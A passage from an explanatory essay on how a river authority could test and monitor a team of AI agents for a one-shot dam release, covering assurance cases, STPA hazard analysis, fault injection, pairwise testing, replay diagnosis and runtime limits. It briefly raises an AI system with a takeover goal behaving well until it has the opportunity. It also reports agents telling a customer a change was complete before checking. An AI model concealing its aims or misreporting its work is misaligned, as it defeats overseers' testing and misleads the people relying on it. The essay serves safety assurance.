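Most tasks are less final than that, because people can often rehearse them, carry them out in stages, or make the early steps reversible. One reader of Yudkowsky's post distinguishes a critical try, which itself prevents another attempt, from a time limit, which may leave room for several. An asteroid heading for Earth sets a time limit, but people who saw it early enough could send a second mission if the first failed. Similarly, the dam has a six-hour limit, but the gates don't have to open all at once.

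Suppose the crew first opens one gate by a tenth and compares the rise downstream with the forecast. A tenfold error in the forecast would be obvious. If this step exposed 80% of bad plans while little water was moving, and the authority could correct them in time, the 4.9% limit on the chance of a bad plan would become a limit of about 1% on the chance of a disaster.

A bridge that stays dry when the dam releases a tenth of the flow may flood at full flow, and no trial of the gates shows whether residents will follow evacuation orders. Each stage also takes time. But the same physics governs the river in the trial and in the real release, whereas an AI system with the goal of taking over might behave well until it had the opportunity. The reply that a task can be done in stages is therefore much stronger for the dam than for Yudkowsky's case.

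### Building a case for the whole from its parts

Engineers who cannot test a whole system often enough can try to combine evidence about its parts in an assurance case, a structured argument that supports one main claim with smaller claims and supports each smaller claim with evidence. For the dam, the main claim might be that the plan will be safe and on time. The smaller claims would be that each of the five stages works, that each of the four handovers preserves what matters, and that nothing else spoils the plan.

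If f is the failure rate of a stage, g is that of a handover, and u is the probability of a failure that the list leaves out, then

failure of the whole ≤ sum of all f + sum of all g + u.

This sum doesn't require failures to be independent, unlike the product rule with separately measured figures, because overlapping failures only make the true total smaller. Suppose each stage and each handover passes 3,000 separate tests without a failure. For 95% confidence in all nine limits at once, each limit has to be about 0.17%, so they add up to 1.6%. This is lower than the 4.9% from the rehearsals, and sending a test message through an interface takes far less than six hours.

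The lack of supplier figures for the handovers weakens the case most. Until someone connects the components and tests them together, the authority has to rely on the 60 rehearsals, and the suppliers' thousands of tests barely improve the limit for the whole system.

Testing every handover still leaves u unknown. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers usually derive a model of the whole from its design, so the model leaves out whatever the designers overlooked. If the authority sees a 5% chance that the list omits something that will spoil the plan, the limit rises from 1.6% to 6.5%. Rehearsals of the whole system can reduce this doubt because they may expose a problem nobody listed, but they are poor at finding rare problems. A mismatch that spoils one run in five would almost certainly have appeared in 60 rehearsals, but one that spoils one run in a hundred would have had a 55% chance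 of not appearing.

The authority also needs evidence about shared errors, and Butler and Finelli show that this can be hard to get. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. Even if it actually failed once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, which is infeasible at the level of reliability aircraft need.

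It may be feasible at the level the dam needs. In the earlier example, the forecasting agent was wrong 3% of the time and the checking agent caught 80% of the errors it didn't share. Over 1,000 simulated floods, the checker should miss about six wrong forecasts if the two agents share no errors, and about 18 if they share half. The authority could tell these cases apart by testing only these two components, if it knows the right answer for each flood.

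Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that a reliability analysis can be accurate only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. This gives the authority another reason to merge stages where it can. With three stages in a row instead of five, it would have two handovers to test instead of four, and fewer combinations of failures to consider.

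## Ways to test the whole system

Suppose the river authority has two weeks before the flood season to test its agents together. It should start with the methods that need the least running time. It can find some faults on paper, without running the agents, and a two-minute exchange between two agents can reveal a fault that would have made a six-hour rehearsal fail.

### Hazard analysis of one command

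System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of looking for dangerous situations in a design before anyone runs it. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, point out that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. In Washington state, for example, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars, the devices disabled all of them, and nobody could drive them ashore. The cars and the ferries worked as designed, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

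An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back, identifies when each command would be dangerous, and finally works out how those situations could arise.

At the dam, the duty officer commands the gates on the scheduling agent's advice, and the gauges and the campsite warden report back. Thomas (2013) distinguishes four ways a command can be dangerous. The table applies them to the command "release 400 cubic metres per second".

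| Kind of error | In the dam case | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The officer doesn't give the command, although the reservoir will be full within the hour | Water flows over the dam |
| Given when unsafe | She gives it while people are still at the campsite | Water reaches people |
| Too early, too late or out of order | She gives it before the evacuation orders go out | Water reaches people |
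| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The gates close after one low reading, while the river is still rising | Water flows over the dam |

JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a Japanese guide to identifying unsafe control actions, recommends a sentence template that names the controller, the command, whether the controller gives it, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter most here because the same command is safe once the campsite is empty.

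The analyst then asks why the officer might give the command too early. Thomas (2025) lists possible causes, including a wrong picture of the situation, delayed feedback, conflicting commands, and missing communication between controllers. Perhaps the routing agent reports "campsite notified" as soon as it has sent a message, and the scheduling agent takes this to mean the campsite is empty. The authority could therefore require the gate software to refuse a large release unless the warden has confirmed within the last 15 minutes that everyone has left. The authority could later test this requirement by sending "campsite notified" without a confirmation and checking that the gates stay shut.

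The work of STPA grows quickly with the size of the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 dangerous commands and 320 scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA costs much less than older methods, while *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Both may be right, since the older methods take a lot of work too. STPA also takes time to learn: Thomas (2024) contrasts a tutorial of a few hours, which leads to superficial analyses, with about 40 hours of hands-on training. The authority could limit the analysis to the three commands it can't take back, which at the same ratio would produce 12 dangerous commands and 48 scenarios.

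A language model could draft the tables, but its mistakes would then end up in the safety analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards in it, such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

STPA doesn't show how often anything goes wrong. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method and argues that its steps need to be reinterpreted when the controller is a trained neural network. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, but they developed the method and so aren't neutral judges of it. The analysis can also miss circumstances that nobody on the team thinks of.

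### Six failures to look for

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report lists six ways in which teams of agents fail, and the authority can use them as a checklist. The last column gives a quick test for each failure.

| Failure mode | What happens | A test for the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake spreads down the chain | Multiply a forecast by ten and see which agent objects |
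| Communication failure | Two agents understand a message differently | Report that the dam wall is "stable" and read the public announcement that follows |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models make the same mistake | Give the forecasting and checking agents the same misleading chart |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | Show the checking agent two confident wrong opinions |
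| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another knows | Tell only the routing agent that a bridge is closed, and see whether it tells the others |
| Mixed motives | Agents' separate goals conflict | Ask one agent to lower the reservoir quickly and another to keep the valley road dry |

The test with "stable" adapts an invented example from Reid and colleagues. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is stable, meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as usual. They all switch on their appliances and cause a second blackout.

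Running each test ten times would take about an afternoon. The tests could easily miss problems outside the list, which covers dealings between agents but not the duty officer's workload or changes to tools.

Reid and colleagues also recommend testing in four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot in the real world, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage checks whether the previous stage's findings still hold, and a discrepancy is a reason to stop and investigate. The pilot for the dam could be a small routine release in dry weather. But people usually supervise a pilot more closely than full deployment, which can hide coordination problems. The authority has only one attempt at full deployment, so it has to learn everything it can from the pilot.

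They suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and reality. With a factor of three, a 2% failure rate would become 6%. If the simulated runs produce no failures, multiplying the observed rate of zero has no effect, so the authority would have to apply the factor to the upper limit on the failure rate instead.

### Testing agents in pairs

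The authority may also have several versions of each agent to choose from. Suppose it needs six agents, one for each of the five stages and one to check, and each comes in three versions. There are 3⁶ = 729 possible teams, and testing each for six hours would take half a year of continuous work. But there are only 135 pairs of versions, because there are 15 ways to choose two of the six agents and nine combinations of versions for each choice.

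Pairwise coverage means choosing complete teams so that every pair of versions appears in at least one team. Twelve well-chosen teams are enough, and running them takes three days. The method works well on ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn and colleagues studied failures in four kinds of program and found that one condition or a combination of two could trigger 70% to 97% of them, depending on the kind of program.

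Agents are harder to test this way because their behaviour varies. Most pairs of versions appear in only one of the 12 teams, so a pair that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing. The 12 teams also contain at most 240 of the 540 possible combinations of three versions, so if a failure needs one particular combination, the chance of including it is at most 44%.

A cross-play matrix tests pairs of agents separately and more often. The authority chooses a short exchange with a known answer, such as turning a forecast into a gate setting. It then runs every version of one agent with every version of the other and records the number of successes in a grid. These are invented results for three forecasting agents and three scheduling agents, with 20 runs for each pair.

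| | Scheduler A | Scheduler B | Scheduler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Forecaster B | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Forecaster C | 12 | 11 | 20 |

Forecaster C works perfectly with Scheduler C and badly with the others, perhaps because one supplier made both and they share a convention. If the authority knows which scheduler it will have, it can choose the best forecaster from that scheduler's column. Otherwise, it should take Forecaster B, whose worst score is 19.

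Only nine of the 15 agent pairs exchange messages, since each stage passes work to the next and the checking agent reviews all five. That leaves 81 version pairs to test. Running each one 20 times, at two minutes per run, would take 54 hours in sequence, or much less if several run at once. Agents that don't exchange messages can still interfere with each other, for example by slowing down a shared server.

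Testing agents in pairs cannot reveal a conflict that arises only among three. In the dam plan, for example, the gate crew, the last convoy and the release could not all be scheduled in the same hour. According to Leveson and Thomas, combining separate analyses of a system's parts works only if there are no feedback loops among them and their interactions can be understood by looking at two parts at a time. In the dam plan, the forecast, the schedule and the gates form such a loop.

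### Sending faulty messages

The next method is fault injection, in which testers deliberately send an agent a bad message and watch the result. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces its use on agents to Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in their own live service to check that the rest would keep working. At the dam, a tester could use these faults.

| Fault | Message | Good response |
|---|---|---|
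| Wrong | A forecast ten times too high | The scheduling agent compares it with the gauge and asks about it |
| Late | A forecast that arrives after its expiry time | The scheduling agent rejects it |
| Missing | No list of road closures | The routing agent reports the gap and doesn't assume that all roads are open |
| Incomplete | A list that omits the eastern district | The routing agent asks for the rest |
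| Contradictory | Two gauges at one place that differ by two metres | The forecasting agent alerts the duty officer |

A suitable version of each fault at each of the four handovers makes 20 tests, or 200 short runs with ten repeats.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults of this sort into 15,882 runs. Teams of agents worked on 100 tasks, from online shopping to software repair, using three models from DeepSeek and Qwen. One agent gathered evidence, and others checked it and made a decision. Of the runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. This figure partly reflects strict scoring, because a run could fail for lack of evidence even when its answer was right.

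Of the 8,335 failures for which the researchers had complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence with required parts removed | 76.2% |
| Evidence with its content changed | 26.3% |
| An old message sent again | 10.0% |
| A request that never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence that never arrived or missed its deadline | 0% |

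An incomplete message, like an error of meaning, can look normal to the next agent. The authority should therefore test how the system handles incomplete messages, even if it has time for few other tests.

In runs with a fault, teams with a second route for the evidence succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with about 3% for teams with only one route. Much of this advantage was built into the experiment, since the fault damaged one route while the other carried a good copy. When the fault came before the routes divided, the second route made almost no difference. On a matched set of runs, adding the second route still fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%.

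A team could also recover if it had another chance to get the information. In one group of 110 runs on website administration, an observation was lost partway through. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of them. The other 28 runs all failed. For the dam, this suggests sending important readings more than once.

The most harmful fault depended on the task. In teams with two routes, changing content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Removing part of the evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all of the software repairs to fail. The authority therefore can't set its priorities from tests of another task.

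Zhou and colleagues also tried two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost requests and removing duplicates fixed 67.9% of them, and checking and refetching evidence fixed the other 32.1%. Refetching stopped working when the same fault affected every source. In some of these tests, the teams with two routes completed every run successfully, but agents had accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of those runs.

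It can also be unfair to blame an agent for accepting a false message. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into 1,191 runs of simulated customer service. In one type of fault, a booking system reported a change that it had not made. Rereading the booking would have shown this, but some agents reread it only after telling the customer that the change was complete. In 44 runs, the agent relied on a false message and also saw evidence against it. The evidence came before the agent first used the false information in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in 27.

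The remedy depends on when the contrary evidence reached the agent. An agent that ignored evidence it already had may need a better model or an independent checker. If the evidence came too late, the harness could read the gate's position automatically after each command. The tester should therefore record when the false message arrived, when the contrary evidence arrived, and when the agent first used the evidence.

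Fault injection can't supply an overall failure rate, because the tester decides how often each fault occurs. It also covers only the faults testers think to inject.

### Changing the order of events

Some failures depend on which of two actions happens first. Suppose the duty officer orders a release and cancels it moments later, but the cancellation reaches the gate software first. The software finds nothing to cancel, then receives the order and opens the gates. Ordinary tests may never produce this sequence, so the harness has to delay messages and deliver them in a chosen order.

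The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its landing software was already running when its legs unfolded. According to Leveson and Thomas, the unfolding legs produced false touchdown signals, which would have done no harm if the software had still been off. Engineers had chosen to start it early to spread out the processor's work, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

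Testing every order in which agents can act soon becomes impossible. Two agents with three actions each can interleave them in 20 ways, and three such agents in 1,680. In ordinary software, though, most order-dependent bugs can be triggered by forcing a certain order between just two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Shan Lu and colleagues examined 105 such bugs in *Learning from Mistakes* (2008) and found that this was enough to trigger 96% of them.

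The authority can list the things that several components change, such as the shared plan and the gates, and find pairs of actions that affect the same thing. Testing six such pairs in both orders, five times each, takes 60 short runs. These tests would miss failures that depend on three or more events, and an agent may handle a sequence well five times and badly the sixth.

### Simulated floods

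Unlike short tests, a simulation of the whole task can show how a team behaves after hours of work, when its early messages are old and its agents have a long history to track. Reid and colleagues recommend that the simulation include the real agents with their final instructions and tools, the messaging system, the safety controls, and an environment that responds to the agents' actions.

The authority can also use pairwise coverage to choose which floods to test. Suppose the water comes from rain or melting snow, by day or by night, with the main bridge open or closed, and with steady or rising inflow. That makes 16 kinds of flood, but five well-chosen ones cover every possible pair of conditions. Cutting off a gauge or adding a faulty agent is also more useful than repeating a normal flood many times, because rare failures seldom appear under normal conditions.

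Testers can't easily save time by running the simulated river faster, because the agents would have less time to think. The harness could instead save the simulation's state after four hours and start several tests from there, as long as it also restores what each agent had seen and written.

A detailed simulation can look realistic and still not match this river. Reid and colleagues point out that more complex simulations are harder to adjust to a particular place. If a language model scores the runs, people should also score a sample of them to measure how often the model is wrong.

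### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a failed test, the authority needs to know what to repair. Agents leave long records of their work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that collects these records, but people must still read them and work out what caused the failure.

Language models cannot yet reliably identify which agent caused a failure, or at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected failure records from 127 agent teams, and people marked the agent and step responsible. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. But in *SSCBench* (October 2026), automated methods could detect whether an agent had relied on a false message, but could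 not reliably identify when it first did so.

Repeated diagnoses can also disagree. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the causes of simulated computer failures. The task is related, although the causes were faulty services and settings rather than faulty agents. The best model found the right cause in at least one run for 89% of cases, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for 51%. The order of the investigation also mattered. When the researchers led the models from the symptoms towards the cause, without giving them new information, the share of cases diagnosed correctly in most runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model.

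A more dependable check is to replay the failed run with one correction. If the forecast looks wrong, the authority restores the state just before it, puts in the right forecast, and lets the other agents continue. Because agents can act differently from one run to the next, it should run the corrected and uncorrected versions perhaps ten times each. If the corrected version succeeds nine times and the uncorrected version once, the forecast was very probably the cause. If they succeed about equally often, the authority has to look for another cause.

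Sometimes no single agent is at fault. With the time-zone error, correcting either agent would fix the plan, so the authority should repair the agreement between them.

### Rehearsal as a test and as training

A full rehearsal brings together all the agents, the real messaging system, the duty officer and the gate crew. It can reveal problems that smaller tests miss, such as an approval that arrives while the officer is on the phone. But each one takes six hours and a whole team, so the authority might manage ten in its two weeks.

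People learn from every rehearsal. The officer finds out which agent tends to be late, and the crew learns what she means by "stand by". An agent that starts each run with an empty memory learns nothing unless someone adds the lesson to its instructions or its harness. Such changes make earlier successes weaker evidence, so the authority could use seven rehearsals to learn, then freeze the system and use the last three as tests. Three successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so the rehearsals would be more useful for training than for showing that the system is reliable.

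Training models on their own coordination failures is harder than writing down lessons from those failures. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) examined 242 records of agents that had misunderstood one another. Only 39 could be turned into a clear question about what a partner knew and what the agent should have done. Training a small model on these questions changed it so little that its answers stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training works.

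### Crews that are new to each other

The best-known evidence that familiarity matters comes from aviation. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. Among those with data on how long the crew had worked together, 7 of 16 accidents (44%) happened on the crew's first flight together and 11 of 15 (73%) on their first day together.

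These percentages come from very few accidents, so their 95% intervals are wide, about 20% to 70% for the first flight and about 45% to 92% for the first day. The percentages also mean little without knowing what share of all flights crews make on their first day together. If that share were a third, 11 or more of the 15 accidents would fall on the first day by chance about once in 550 times. If it were half, that would happen about once in 17 times, and the evidence would be much weaker.

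In a NASA experiment reported in *Crew Factors in Flight Operations III* (1986), Clayton Foushee and colleagues put 20 airline crews through a simulated flight with a mechanical problem. Half had just finished three days of flying, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days. The tired crews performed better on the whole, and the researchers attributed this mainly to their recent experience together. With ten crews in each group, though, it is hard to separate familiarity from recent practice at flying.

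In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied more than 38,000 heart operations. Surgeons who had recently operated more often at a hospital had lower patient death rates there, but their experience at other hospitals made no clear difference. The benefit could come from knowing the team, the equipment or the hospital's routines.

The evidence applies fairly directly to the duty officer and the gate crew. It is weaker for the agents, which don't get tired or nervous with strangers. Agents that keep no memory of a partner are also as unfamiliar with it on every run as they were on the first. The authority can copy a useful lesson into every agent at once, which it can't do with people. Experiments that pair unfamiliar agents are better evidence about agents than accident records are.

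### Testing or simplifying

One objection is that the two weeks would be better spent simplifying the system. Removing a handover prevents it from failing, but a handover can still fail after testing, and the team may have no time to repair the faults that testing finds. If the authority merges five stages into three and keeps the checking agent, the number of possible teams falls from 729 to 81, version pairs from 135 to 54, and connections from nine to five. Nine teams are then enough to cover every pair, instead of 12.

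The objection is right about what to do first, but it is less convincing as a reason not to test, because simplifying a system can remove something it needs. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the extra route made the teams more complicated but saved many runs. Extra parts can also do harm. Dale Mackall reported in 1988 that all the software problems in the flight tests of one NASA experimental aircraft came from the software that managed its backup systems. The authority therefore can't decide which parts to remove just by counting them.

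Hazard analysis can help the authority decide what to merge and what to test, and it doesn't require running the system. The authority could spend the first few days on this analysis, merge the stages that depend most closely on each other, and use the remaining time to test the handovers that are left. It would still have to test the merged agents, because each now has a larger job, which its supplier may not have tested.

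### Monitoring the real run

During the real release, the authority can still find errors that its tests missed, if it knows what to watch for. Pan and colleagues recommend giving each agent an operating procedure that states which tools it may use, when it must stop or ask for help, and which actions a person must confirm. Separate software must enforce these limits so that the agent cannot waive them. The authority could set the following limits before the season.

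| What it watches | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The river compared with the forecast | Two readings in a row more than 15% apart from it | No further gates open until the officer has checked the river |
| The age of the forecast | 45 minutes | The scheduling agent may no longer use it |
| The agents' commands | Any command outside the approved list | The harness disconnects the agent |
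| The time | Five hours and five minutes without an approved plan | The crew begins the standard release |

Limits that are too sensitive cause needless stops. A check every ten minutes makes 36 checks in six hours. If each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 52%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts the chance of a needless stop to about 1.4%, but it delays stopping the release for a real problem by ten minutes. A stuck gauge will give the same wrong reading twice, so the officer also needs a second gauge or someone at the river.

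The limits should be set in advance because people who have spent five hours working on a plan are tempted to explain away an alarm. The authority also needs limits for deciding whether to start. For example, if the gate software accepts even one unconfirmed release in the final tests, the agents could still draft evacuation routes but would have no access to the gates. Each limit should also be triggered at least once in a rehearsal, since a stop command can get lost or arrive late like any other message.
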